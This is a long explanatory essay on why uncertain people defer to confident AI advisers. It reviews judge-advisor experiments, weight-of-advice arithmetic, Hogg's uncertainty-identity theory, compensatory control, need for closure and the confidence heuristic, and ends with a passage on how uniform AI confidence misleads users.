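# Why Uncertain People Defer to Confident AI Systems, and What Follows

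## What it means to defer to an AI adviser, and how deference is measured

To defer to an adviser is to adopt its answer in place of one's own judgment, whether or not the answer is right. AI chatbots have made this easy and inexpensive at any hour. For example, a woman starts a new blood-pressure tablet and finds a week later that her ankles have swollen. Unsure whether to ring her doctor, she asks a chatbot and gets one polished answer, which is that such swelling is common with these drugs and usually harmless. She does not ring. The answer may be right and have saved her a morning in a waiting room, or the swelling may be an early sign of heart failure. She has deferred in either case, and she cannot tell which is true.

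People can be persuaded by an AI's answer even when it is badly wrong. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar gave 477 people false health information through what they presented as a new AI health assistant. Participants who got the more conversational version found the information more credible, even when it amounted to claiming that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Liao and Sundar measured belief but did not ask participants to choose a treatment.

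### How many people ask AI for advice

About half of US adults (49%) now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and 24% use them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 people in February. The most common use is searching for information, at 42%. A fifth of adults get medical advice from chatbots, and a tenth use them for emotional support or advice.

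Health questions look even more common when researchers ask about them in detail. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) asked 3,488 US adults in June about eight possible reasons for using chatbots for health, and 34% chose at least one. The list included uses that many people would not call advice, such as making sense of lab results, so the difference between 20% and 34% does not necessarily mean growth. A quarter of adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% have asked one whether to see a doctor, the same question the woman with the swollen ankles had.

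*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and Britain use AI every day, compared with almost 40% in Brazil.

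The headline of Morga (2026), *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*, overstates the result of the Gallup survey of 5,075 US adults that it covers. The exact figure is 18%, and it describes only those who had sought financial guidance in the past year, as Kemp makes clear in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*. Three-quarters of Americans had, so about 14% of all adults asked an AI system. Kemp also sees a divide between use and trust, because only 3% of adults have a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise and about 30% have at least some. But these totals alone do not establish that people turn to an adviser they distrust, since the 14% who asked could all be among the 30% with some confidence.

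People act on AI advice less often than they ask for it. In Verasight's March survey of 1,000 US adults, *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026), 25% had used AI for some financial purpose, 9% had made a decision about saving, budgeting or spending based on what they learned, and 5% had made a specific investment. The 9% may include people who checked the answer carefully first, so the figure may overstate deference.

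### The judge-advisor experiment

To see whether someone has deferred, a researcher needs to know what that person would have answered alone. The standard method is the judge-advisor experiment. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* credits Sniezek and Buckley with introducing it to study how people use advice. The participant, acting as judge, gives a first answer, sees the adviser's answer, and then gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first. Researchers designed the method for human advisers and later applied it to AI.

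When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a man guesses that insuring his car will cost $100 a month. An AI system estimates $160, and he settles on $145. He has moved $45 of the $60 between his guess and the advice, so the weight is 45/60, or 0.75. The weight would be 0 if he had kept his guess and 1 if he had fully adopted the advice. It is undefined when the advice equals the first guess, and it falls outside the range from 0 to 1 when someone overshoots the advice or moves away from it.

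Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested good advice. The adviser's description was the only characteristic that independently predicted how far participants moved; age and gender made no difference.

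Some experiments with AI advisers have found higher weights. In a forecasting task in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants gave a single AI recommendation an estimated weight of 0.65. When two AI systems each offered a forecast, participants gave their own first forecast a weight of 0.35 and divided the rest between the systems. These results don't establish that people give machines more weight than they give other people, because the tasks differ. The 95% confidence interval around the 0.65 also runs from 0.42 to 0.79, which includes the 48% that Bailey and colleagues found for good-sounding advisers.

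Deference in the strict sense is a weight of 1, so a mean weight is a poor measure of how often people defer. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who ignores the advice on 70% of questions and adopts it outright on the other 30%. That person has a mean weight of 0.3, the same as someone who always moves three-tenths of the way toward the advice and never defers. Earlier researchers who plotted individual weights had found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1, a sign that people mix these habits. Love and colleagues then tested 89 participants, who judged the proportions of blue and orange in a moving display, saw a bot's estimate, answered again and learned the correct answer. The most common strategy was to average their own estimate with the bot's. Whether that carries over to a chatbot's answer about swollen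 ankles is doubtful, because the decision to call a doctor is yes or no.

When a question has only two possible answers, researchers can't measure how far people move toward the advice, so the natural measure is how often they switch answers when the advice contradicts them. Participants in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then read the AI system's prediction with an explanation, and predicted and rated again. The confidence ratings can show a weaker effect, where someone keeps the same answer but becomes less confident in it.

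Chatbots mostly produce prose, which fits neither scheme. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan four events, including a camping trip and a staff retreat, and let them request a plan that ChatGPT had written beforehand. They measured reliance by the textual similarity between the AI plan and the plan each participant submitted. They had also deleted one key step from every AI plan. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but did not check it well enough to add the missing step.

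Asking people how far they trust an AI system is not a reliable way to measure deference, because their stated trust and their behaviour can differ. Love and colleagues cite some studies in which the two matched closely and others in which they differed so much that one team named the mismatch the "trust reliance paradox".

The weights measured in the laboratory may understate how much people defer at home. The experiment requires people to write down an answer before they see the advice, which could make them readier to defend it. The woman in the opening case never wrote down a first answer, and may never have formed one.

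### Why a high rate of following proves nothing by itself

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or not. That makes four outcomes:

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| The person does not follow it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

The rate at which a person follows an AI system can't be interpreted without knowing the system's accuracy. Suppose someone follows the system on 90 of 100 questions. If the system is right on 95, the person followed at most five wrong answers. If it is right on only 60, the person followed at least 30 wrong answers. Even knowing the accuracy is not enough. If the system is right on 90, the person may have followed all 90 right answers, or may have followed all ten wrong ones and rejected ten right ones. Researchers have to compare the answers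 question by question to distinguish these cases. They also have to set aside the questions on which the person and the system agreed from the start, because following then changes nothing.

With numerical advice, over-reliance also includes giving advice more weight than its accuracy warrants. When the man raised his estimate of his insurance cost from $100 to $145, he gave the advice a weight of 0.75, whether or not the change made him more accurate. The change cut his error from $50 to $5 if the true cost is $150, but increased it from $5 to $40 if the true cost is $105.

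If the two sources err independently, and neither leans high or low, the weight on advice that makes the final answers most accurate over many such questions is V(self) / (V(self) + V(adviser)), where V is a source's average squared error. Two equally good sources give 0.5, the figure that Bailey and colleagues treat as a rational use of advice. The weight should be 0.8 for an adviser whose typical error is half the man's own, and 0.2 for one whose typical error is twice his. His 0.75 is slightly too low for the better adviser and nearly four times what it should be for the worse.

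Outside the laboratory, people rarely learn whether the advice they received was correct. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* that physicians often never learn whether a diagnosis was correct, and that financial advisers may wait months or years to see how an investment turns out. They designed their own experiment on personal finance to reflect this, so participants never found out whether they or the AI system had been right. The lack of feedback also limits what user satisfaction can show about the quality of advice. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 95% of people who use chatbots for health consider the information at least somewhat helpful, but a patient who stayed at home on bad advice and recovered anyway would presumably also call it helpful.

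Some people in a group can also over-rely on advice while others under-rely on it, so that the two cancel out in the group's average. According to earlier research summarised by Wolczynski and colleagues, novices tend to follow even poor advice, while experts tend to discount even superior advice. For example, experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore a correct AI reading, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, and novices were more likely to be misled by an incorrect one.

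### Three things that go by the name of uncertainty

Uncertain people are widely thought to be the most likely to defer, but "uncertain" can describe at least three conditions. Task uncertainty is not knowing the answer to the question at hand, as when the woman does not know why her ankles have swollen. Self-confidence is a person's estimate of how likely their unaided answer is to be right, and hers is low. Self-uncertainty is doubt about who one is, where one belongs and how one should act. A man whose marriage has just ended may feel a lot of this doubt and still be sure how to file his taxes.

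Task uncertainty and low self-confidence usually occur together, which is why people confuse them. But one can occur without the other when someone misjudges their own knowledge. For example, a patient who firmly believes that antibiotics cure flu does not know how to treat it, but feels no need to ask. A student may know the right answer but think it has only a 40% chance of being right.

Most of the evidence on advice concerns self-confidence. In the event-planning study, participants were more likely to request the AI plan when they were less confident in themselves and more confident in the AI system. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* likewise attributes advice discounting to the combination of the judge's confidence in their first answer and a lack of trust in the advice. Wolczynski and colleagues conclude that the difference between experts and novices comes mainly from how expert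 people feel, which may not match their credentials.

There is less evidence on task uncertainty. Bailey and colleagues found that people took more advice on questions without a settled answer, such as stock forecasts, than on questions of fact, such as the number of coins in a jar. This difference appeared only when the adviser's description gave no hint of quality.

Researchers have hardly studied self-uncertainty, or doubt about who one is, in these experiments. The closest finding comes from earlier work reported in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*. Participants took more advice when experimenters made them anxious before the task, and lowered self-esteem accounted for the effect. But low self-esteem is not the same as self-uncertainty. Research on why uncertain people support strong leaders, which some writers extend to AI, is largely about self-uncertainty, so an experiment that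 lowers someone's confidence about a sum does not test its claims.

### Four views of why people defer

One view is that people defer because not knowing is unpleasant, and a confident answer ends the discomfort, as a strong leader might. Another is that deference is a reasonable response to apparent competence, because confident advisers are often better informed than hesitant ones and the user has little else to judge by. Researchers who study automation bias, which means relying on an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing the evidence, think the decisive moment comes after the machine has answered, when people stop checking. A fourth view is that people instead trust AI advice too little, because they usually discount advice and so lose the benefit of answers better than their own.

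## The view that people defer to escape uncertainty

Before chatbots existed, social psychologists developed the theories behind the idea that people defer to escape uncertainty. They wanted to explain why people join extreme groups, support autocratic leaders or believe in a God who intervenes in their lives. None of their studies described here involved an AI adviser, so applying the theories to AI relies on analogy. The analogy with leaders is the most fully worked out.

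### From self-doubt to strong leaders

Michael Hogg's uncertainty-identity theory describes step by step how doubt might lead people to a strong leader. It begins with self-uncertainty, or doubt about who one is. Hogg (2014), in *From Uncertainty to Extremism*, argues that this doubt is unpleasant because people who feel it can't plan what to do or predict what will happen to them. Resolving uncertainty takes mental effort, so people focus on the uncertainties that matter to them, and those about the self matter most.

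In *Uncertainty, Group Identification and Intergroup Behavior*, Hogg (2024) argues that the same uncertainty can be an exciting challenge or a threat, depending on whether people think they have the means to resolve it, such as time, money or friends. He expects the worst consequences when people see it as a threat because they think they lack those means, though he notes that no one has yet tested this part of the theory directly.

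Hogg thinks that identifying with a group is one of the best ways to end self-uncertainty. Members share a picture of how "we" think and behave, which he calls a prototype. People who come to see themselves as members apply this prototype to themselves, and the other members confirm it. For example, a father whose marriage has just ended knew how to be a husband but is now unsure who he is. If he joins a strict church, he learns what it expects of a divorced father, and the congregation treats him as one of its own.

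A loose circle of colleagues would help him less. Hogg predicts that uncertain people will prefer groups with sharp boundaries, common goals and agreement about what members are like, because those groups define most clearly who their members are. He also predicts that they will try to make their existing groups more clear-cut.

Members have to find out what their group's norms are. The most reliable guides are the people who best fit the group's prototype, and they tend to be its leaders. A directive leader tells members what to think and do, which leaves less room for doubt. Hogg therefore expects uncertain people to pay more attention to their leaders, to comply with them more, and quite possibly to welcome autocratic ones.

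The early experiments tested only the link between uncertainty and groups. Researchers asked people to interpret clear or ambiguous pictures, or to estimate the number of objects in a picture that held either very few or too many to count, and then put them into makeshift groups. Participants identified with their group and favoured it only when the task had left them uncertain. The researchers assumed that uncertainty about the task would make students in a psychology laboratory doubt themselves. If they were right, not knowing an answer can sometimes lead to self-doubt, and the theory may apply to more everyday questions than its definition suggests.

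The link between self-uncertainty and identification with a group looks weak across studies. Hogg cites a meta-analysis of 35 studies with 4,657 participants as confirmation, but the average correlation was only 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. That average combines positive and negative results. The correlation was 0.23 when researchers created uncertainty with a judgment task, 0.14 when they asked people directly about their self-doubt or prompted them to dwell on it, and −0.26 when the doubt concerned the group's own identity. The negative correlation fits the theory, since a group that doesn't know what it stands for can't reassure anyone. Even a correlation of 0.23 means that uncertainty accounts for only about 5% of the differences in how strongly people identify with a group.

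### Uncertain followers and autocratic leaders

In the study closest to the claim about leaders, *Self-uncertainty and support for autocratic leadership*, Rast, Hogg and Giessner (2013) surveyed 215 employees about how uncertain they felt about themselves, how autocratic their leader at work was, and how far they supported that leader. An autocratic leader makes the important decisions alone and expects others to carry them out. Less self-uncertain employees gave more support to non-autocratic leaders, while more self-uncertain employees gave more support to autocratic ones. The effect was mediated by how typical of the group the leader seemed to employees.

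A survey like this can't show that uncertainty caused the support. A domineering boss may make employees doubt themselves, or trouble at a company may both make staff anxious and lead bosses to stop consulting them. Supporting a leader is also different from deferring to one. An employee can want a firm leader and still think the boss is wrong about next year's sales.

An experiment could settle the question of cause, but the one Kincaid (2022) reports in *Uncertainty-Evoking Leader Rhetoric and Support for Unexpected Leaders* did not. She showed 115 Canadian students a statement from a candidate for a student leadership post. The candidate promised either to consult people (the democratic version) or to decide alone (the autocratic version), in language meant to make readers feel more or less uncertain. On a nine-point scale, students gave the democratic candidate 6.2 on average and the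 autocratic one 3.2, and the uncertain language did not narrow the gap. But the language did not make students feel more uncertain either, so the result does not count against the theory. Kincaid adds that the sample was too small, and that the autocratic candidate may have been too extreme for students to support under any conditions.

Self-doubt may also have opposite effects on different people. Schoel and colleagues (2011), whose work Kincaid cites, found that self-uncertainty led people with low and unstable self-esteem to associate autocratic leadership more strongly with success. People with high and stable self-esteem reacted to uncertainty by leaning further towards democratic leaders. If uncertainty likewise makes some users defer more to advice and others less, the two effects could cancel out in an average over all users.

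Researchers have looked for the same pattern in whole populations. Kakkar and Sivanathan (2017), in *When the appeal of a dominant leader trumps a prestige leader*, distinguished dominant leaders, who are forceful and controlling, from prestigious ones, whom people respect for their skill and knowledge. They asked 750 Americans how they would vote in the 2016 presidential election, and compared the answers with rates of poverty, unemployment and vacant housing in each person's postal area. People in areas with more economic hardship were more likely to prefer Donald Trump, whom a separate sample had rated as more dominant than Hillary Clinton. They were also more likely to reject both candidates, which doesn't suggest that they simply wanted a strong leader. In a second survey, of 1,403 Americans, people in areas with more hardship wanted more dominance and less prestige in a local leader.

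Their third study used survey answers from 138,323 people in 69 countries. When unemployment rose, people looked more favourably on "having a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections". The effect was tiny, about 0.01 points on a four-point scale for each one-unit increase in unemployment. The economic measures in all three studies also describe places, so a person with a secure job in a poor district may not feel uncertain.

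Jiménez, Flitton and Mesoudi (2021), in *When do people prefer dominant over prestigious political leaders?*, returned to the international survey and used the respondents' own reports of hardship and worry, with a sample of 52,325 people in 54 countries. People who worried about their jobs or their children's education, or whose families had gone without food or medicine, were more likely to favour a strong leader, although those who had gone without a cash income were less likely to. The same people were more likely to favour "having experts, not government, make decisions". Jiménez and colleagues conclude that hardship may increase the wish for leadership of any kind. They also reanalysed the data on the 2016 election and found that political ideology predicted people's choice far better than the local economy did. Adding the economic measures to the original model had increased the variation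 it explained by only half a percentage point.

This criticism weakens the claim about dominant leaders but supports the analogy with AI. A chatbot resembles an expert much more than a strongman, and if economically insecure people are drawn to experts too, an AI adviser doesn't need to be domineering to appeal to them. But wanting experts in hard times may be sensible. Someone who has lost a job has more problems to solve, and could want competent help without seeking relief from the feeling of uncertainty.

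### The argument from leaders to AI advisers

The extension to AI can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Uncertainty is unpleasant, and people who feel it want it to end.
2. A definite answer from someone or something else can end it, whether or not the answer is right.
3. Directive leaders relieve uncertainty because their directions are definite, and any other source of definite answers could do the same.
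4. AI systems give definite answers to almost any question.

If all four are true, uncertain people will tend to adopt an AI system's answers, including some wrong ones.

The claim that AI systems give definite answers is the easiest to accept. Chatbots do hedge, but a user who dislikes this can tell them to choose. Many of the questions people ask also have answers that someone could find with enough effort. Kakkar and Sivanathan expect their effect to hold only for this kind of uncertainty, not for uncertainty about random events such as earthquakes.

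The idea that a wrong answer can bring relief also has some support. Hogg argues that people never reach complete certainty and stop seeking it once they feel certain enough, which can happen before they have the truth. The woman with the swollen ankles stopped worrying when she read that the swelling was usually harmless, and she would have felt the same relief if the answer had been false.

Uncertainty is only sometimes unpleasant. People read detective novels and bet on horses, and Hogg himself accepts that uncertainty can be exhilarating. He also limits uncertainty-identity theory to doubts that involve the self. The woman who asked about her ankles may have been frightened, but nothing suggests that she doubted who she was. The theory applies much better to the divorced man, if he asks a chatbot what kind of father he should be now.

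### An adviser that belongs to no group

The weakest premise is that any source of definite answers could replace a leader. In Hogg's theory, leaders relieve followers' self-uncertainty by giving directions that show what "we" are like, and followers heed those directions because the leader is one of "us". An AI adviser does not belong to the user's church, profession or nation, and it does not share the group's fate even if it says "we".

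Several findings suggest that group identity matters. Among the 215 employees, the effect operated through how typical of the group the leader seemed. In the 69-country data, Kakkar and Sivanathan found that unemployment's indirect effect on support for a strong leader, through a lack of personal control, was about twice as strong among people who were prouder of their nationality. *Who trusts charismatic leaders who champion change?* (Rast, Hogg and Giessner, 2016) likewise found that the effect of uncertainty on which leaders people trusted depended on how important the group was to them. If uncertain people's support for leaders depends this much on group identity, the leadership studies give little reason to expect them to defer to a machine.

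A defender of the analogy could reply that uncertain people become less particular about who leads them. Hogg describes an experiment in which students normally preferred a student leader who was typical of their group to one who was atypical. When the researchers raised the students' self-uncertainty, this preference shrank or disappeared, entirely because the students supported the atypical leader more. He takes this as evidence of a general desire for leadership. If uncertain people will accept an atypical leader, perhaps they will also accept an adviser from outside the group.

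Later results make this reply less convincing. Ouyang, Kincaid and colleagues describe the research on typical and atypical leaders as mixed, and ran two studies to find out why. Uncertainty weakened the advantage of being typical for leaders already in office, as in the earlier experiment, but strengthened it for candidates seeking office. A new adviser with no record in the group seems closer to a candidate than to an incumbent. If so, uncertainty would make its outsider status a bigger handicap.

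Kincaid's other experiment, with 138 students, suggests that the answer may depend on the follower. The typical candidate lost the advantage when the candidate's statement was full of uncertainty, but only among students who did not feel strongly attached to their university. People with weak ties to a group might therefore be most open to an outsider, including an AI system. This evidence is weak, however, because Kincaid did not measure self-uncertainty in this experiment, and similar language did not raise it in the later experiment on autocratic candidates, where Kincaid did measure it.

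An AI adviser might also take on a group's identity. The studies in *‘Of the group’ and ‘for the group’* found that leaders who were not typical of a group could still win followers if they identified strongly with it. A trade union or a church could give its members a chatbot that speaks in its name and defends its interests. We don't know whether members would believe that a machine identifies with them, but such a chatbot would at least be closer to a leader than a general-purpose one is.

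A simpler explanation also gives the group a role. Leaders matter in Hogg's theory partly because they are good sources of information about the group's norms, and a chatbot can supply that information without belonging to the group. The divorced man can ask one what his church teaches about remarriage. It can't give him acceptance by the other members, and Hogg considers such validation important, "perhaps critical", for reducing self-uncertainty. On this explanation, the chatbot would be helping the man follow his church, and most of his deference would be to the church.

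### Compensatory control

Aaron Kay and colleagues proposed that people want to feel in control of their lives and that, when they lose this feeling, they look for order outside themselves. They may put more faith in a government or a God, or see patterns where there are none. This idea, called compensatory control theory, explains why people seek outside authority even when no group is involved. Applied to AI, it suggests that people who feel their lives are out of control will be more willing to rely on a system that seems to have things under control.

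In the best-known experiment, Kay and colleagues (2008) had participants recall events from their own lives in a way that either strengthened or threatened their sense of control, then asked about their belief in God. Those whose sense of control was threatened believed more strongly in a God who controls events. The effect disappeared when the questions presented God as a creator, which suggested that people wanted control in particular and not just comfort.

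That experiment had only nine people in each group. In *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2019) calculated that a study of this size had at most a 17% chance of detecting an effect as large as later research suggested. They preregistered a repeat of the experiment, with Kay himself as a co-author, and ran it with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. Threatening people's sense of control did not increase their belief in a controlling God in either country, and the data gave moderate to strong evidence of no effect. In the American sample, but not the Dutch one, people who generally felt less in control of their lives believed more strongly in a controlling God. *God and the government*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of the 2008 paper and records it as failed.

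The wider theory has held up somewhat better than its most famous experiment. Hoogeveen and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 55 studies in which threats to control increased people's preference for order and structure, with a correlation of 0.24. Other researchers later found a probable coding error that had hidden signs of publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often. Their corrected correlation was 0.19. Hoogeveen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a loss of control affected how much people endorsed horoscope descriptions. Horoscopes may be the closest thing in this research to a chatbot, since they give fluent personal guidance and belong to no group.

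The evidence that a lack of control draws people to leaders is weak. Kakkar and Sivanathan found that a lack of control helped to explain the link between unemployment and support for a strong leader, but it accounted for only 0.0002 points on the four-point scale, about a fiftieth of an already tiny effect. When Jiménez and colleagues took people's own economic worries into account, lack of control no longer reliably predicted support for strong leaders or for experts.

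The theory's predictions about advice are also unclear. In the original experiment people turned to a God who intervenes, but a chatbot that only explains why ankles swell does not intervene. An AI system that books the appointment and orders the new tablets would fit the theory better. Asking a chatbot could also restore a person's own sense of control. The woman might learn which warning signs to watch for and feel more able to manage by herself, which would give her less reason to adopt the advice without question.

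### Need for closure

Need for closure is the preference for a definite answer, almost any answer, over continued ambiguity. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski developed the idea, and in a 1996 paper he and Donna Webster described two tendencies that follow from it. People who want closure "seize" on the first information that offers an answer, then "freeze" on that answer and resist reopening the question. Some people feel the need more strongly than others, and circumstances such as time pressure can increase it in anyone.

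Kruglanski has applied the idea to groups, which can supply closure by agreeing on what is true. According to Kincaid, Kruglanski and his colleagues found in 2003 that groups whose members had a high need for closure were more likely to develop an autocratic structure. One possible reason is that a discussion ends sooner when one person dominates it. But the theory does not require a group or a leader, and the unanswered question does not have to be about the self, so it fits the woman with the swollen ankles much better. She wants to know whether to ring her doctor, and the chatbot's answer settles the question for her. If she freezes on that answer, she may not reconsider even when the swelling gets worse.

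Of the three theories, need for closure is therefore the easiest to apply to AI. It does not need the premise about leaders, because it holds that a definite answer is satisfying in itself, whatever its source. But it lacks evidence about advice, since a finding about how groups organise themselves does not show that an individual who wants closure will accept a stranger's answer, let alone a machine's.

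The theory also does not always predict deference. Someone who already has an answer can get closure by keeping it. For example, a strong need for closure should make a patient who is sure that antibiotics cure flu more likely to dismiss a chatbot that disagrees. The need for closure could therefore make people rely too much on AI when they start without an opinion and too little when they start with one. Freezing would also explain why the judge-advisor experiment, which requires participants to answer before they see advice, might understate deference at home.

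Need for closure is also hard to tell apart from a reasonable response to confidence, because both would lead people to prefer a firm answer to a hedged one. A study could separate them by telling people that two AI systems are equally accurate, but that one answers firmly and the other hedges. People who want closure would still prefer the firm system, while people who treat confidence as a sign of competence would no longer have a reason to.

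## The view that deference is a reasonable response to apparent competence

The woman with the swollen ankles may have wanted relief, but she also had an ordinary reason to accept the chatbot's answer, since it probably drew on far more knowledge of blood-pressure tablets than she has. Someone who knows little should rely on someone who knows more, as patients rely on doctors. AI systems now outperform most people on a wide range of factual and technical questions, so people who follow them will usually do better than people who don't. Even if an answer turns out to be wrong, it was reasonable to follow it.

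Users seldom know how accurate an AI system is on the question in front of them, so they have to infer it, often from how confident the answer sounds. Whether their deference is reasonable therefore depends on how reliable that inference is and how much harm a mistaken one would do.

### How much weight an adviser deserves

The harm can be worked out. Take a driver who has to estimate how long journeys across an unfamiliar city will take. Her estimates are too high about as often as they are too low, and their errors have a standard deviation (SD), which is roughly the size of a typical error, of 20 minutes. She asks an AI system whose errors are unrelated to hers, and gives its estimate a weight of w. Her final error is then

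final error = (1 − w) × own error + w × adviser's error

Because the two errors are unrelated and each averages out to zero, the expected squared error is

(1 − w)² × V(self) + w² × V(adviser)

where V is the variance, or the SD squared. If w is too small, she keeps too much of her own error, and if it is too large, she takes on too much of the adviser's. The best w lies where the slope of this expression is zero:

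−2(1 − w) × V(self) + 2w × V(adviser) = 0

Solving for w gives the formula for the best weight that appeared earlier:

w = V(self) / (V(self) + V(adviser))

Suppose the system sounds as though its errors have a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The driver's own variance is 400 and the system's apparent variance is 100, so she gives the system's estimate a weight of 400/500, or 0.8. How accurate her combined estimate is depends on the system's true accuracy. The errors below are expected squared errors.

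| Adviser's true SD | Error at weight 0.8 | Best weight | Error at best weight | Error without advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 80 | 0.8 | 80 | 400 |
| 20 minutes | 272 | 0.5 | 200 | 400 |
| 40 minutes | 1,040 | 0.2 | 320 | 400 |

If the system is only as good as she is, trusting it too much raises her squared error from 200 to 272. She still does much better than she would have done alone, because unrelated errors partly cancel even when the weights are wrong. If the system's true SD is 40 minutes, the advice makes her squared error 2.6 times what it would have been without it. The advice helps as long as the system's SD is below about 24.5 minutes, so she can think the system more than twice as precise as it is and still gain from asking.

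That margin is wide, but it depends on errors averaging out. If the system's estimates were always 30 minutes too low, giving them a weight of 0.8 would lower each of her estimates by 24 minutes, and she would do better alone.

The woman with the swollen ankles must either ring her doctor or not, so she cannot move 80% of the way towards the system's answer. When a question has only two answers, the arithmetic favours complete deference to the better judge. Suppose a user would get 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and an AI system would get 80, again with unrelated errors. They will disagree on about 44 questions, and the system will be right on 32 of those. A user who always follows the system gets 80 right, while one who overrides it on a random half of the disagreements gets only 70. Overriding the system improves the user's score only if more than half of the overrides fall on the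 12 questions where the user is right and the system is wrong.

People also have to judge their own accuracy, and they do this badly when an AI system is involved. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, who gave people logic problems like those in the American law-school entrance test. In one study, participants who had an AI system's help scored about three points above the usual level but overestimated their scores by about four points. People who overestimate their ability like this may give too little weight to the next piece of advice.

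A belief about the partner can also lower self-confidence. *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence*, a PsyPost article, describes an experiment in which participants felt less sure of their decisions when they thought their partner was a machine. They also switched answers more often, although they performed no worse. Someone who thinks a machine is the better judge has reason to give its answer more weight, but not to think their own has become less accurate.

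### Why people treat confidence as a sign of knowledge

Users rarely know how often an adviser is wrong, so they rely on cues, and confidence is among the most influential. Taking confidence as a sign of knowledge is called the confidence heuristic. Thomas and McFadyen, who proposed the idea in 1995, assumed that people sound confident in proportion to what they know, and that listeners find confident claims more persuasive. They proved that two people with the same interests but different information can reach the best joint decision this way without explaining their evidence, which is useful when the evidence is hard to put into words.

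Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, tested whether knowledge makes people more confident and whether that confidence makes them more persuasive. Pairs of students had two minutes to discuss which of nine photographs showed a suspect. Each student had a police-style composite picture that the other could not see. One picture was a good likeness of the suspect, and the other did not closely resemble any of the photographs. The students earned 40 pence each if they both chose the right face, 20 pence if they chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they disagreed.

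The student with the good likeness prevailed on 61% of trials and the other student on 32%. Badly informed students chose the right face much more often with a partner, 60% of the time, than people in a pilot study who worked alone with the poor likeness, who chose it 7% of the time. Talking to someone who knew less slightly reduced well-informed students' accuracy, from 73% to 66%. In an easier task with geometric shapes, the better-informed student prevailed on 86% of trials and the other on 8%.

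Pulford and colleagues found similar effects when pairs could only exchange text messages. The effects therefore don't require tone of voice or facial expression, which makes it more plausible that people would apply the heuristic to a chatbot. Students with strong evidence also tended to suggest an answer first, and in the face experiment pairs adopted the first suggestion about two and a half times as often as they rejected it. Someone who asks a chatbot before forming an opinion always gets the chatbot's suggestion first.

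The same experiments offer some evidence against the idea that people defer to escape ambiguity. The researchers measured the students' need for closure in both the face and the shape tasks, and found no sign that it affected who persuaded whom. Knowledge and confidence mattered far more. But every student stood to lose money by disagreeing, which could have hidden an effect of need for closure that would appear in other settings.

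### Why the heuristic works among people

Confidence is informative only if ignorant people can't gain by faking it. A used-car dealer who promises that a car will last five more years may know more about it than the buyer does. But Pulford and colleagues point out that the buyer has little reason to be persuaded by the dealer's confidence, because their interests differ.

Even advisers with mixed motives have some reason to be careful, because confident mistakes can hurt them. In *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, Vullioud, Clément and colleagues argue that speakers who sound confident commit themselves to their message and accept that they will suffer, perhaps in reputation, if it proves unreliable. This gives listeners a reason to believe them. If a valve turns out to be fine, a plumber who said "it's definitely the valve" will look worse than one who said "it might be the valve".

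People penalize confident sources when they learn of a mistake. *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking* (Woo, 2025) describes research by Tenney and colleagues in which confident witnesses lost credibility when part of their testimony proved false, while less confident witnesses kept theirs. Recruiters likewise marked down applicants whose confidence did not match their accuracy.

The penalty only roughly aligns people's confidence with their accuracy. In one set of experiments that Woo reviews, advisers' confidence was on average about 10% higher than their accuracy. In another, pairs of people tried to identify which of them was more accurate. They were right only half the time, though they were on average 74% sure. Many overconfident advisers are sincere. According to van der Weele and Schwardmann's *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser*, people deceive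 themselves into greater confidence when they can profit by persuading others, and the added confidence makes them more persuasive.

Listeners may even prefer overconfidence. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had students evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence roughly matched how often they were right, and the other was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and the advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable they seemed. The heuristic can thus lead people to choose the worse adviser even when they can see both advisers' estimates.

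### When every answer sounds sure

An adviser's confidence is useful evidence to the extent that the adviser sounds more confident when right than when wrong. Suppose a human adviser answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. She sounds sure on 54 of her 60 right answers and on 12 of her 40 wrong ones. Of her 66 confident answers, 54 are right, so a listener who hears her sound sure can raise their estimate that she is right from 60% to 82%. Now suppose an AI system also gets 60 right, but sounds sure on 57 of its right answers and 38 of its wrong ones. Of its 95 confident answers, 57 are right, which is still 60%. Its confidence carries no information about whether it is right, so a user who relies on it as they would on the human adviser's confidence will trust the system too much.

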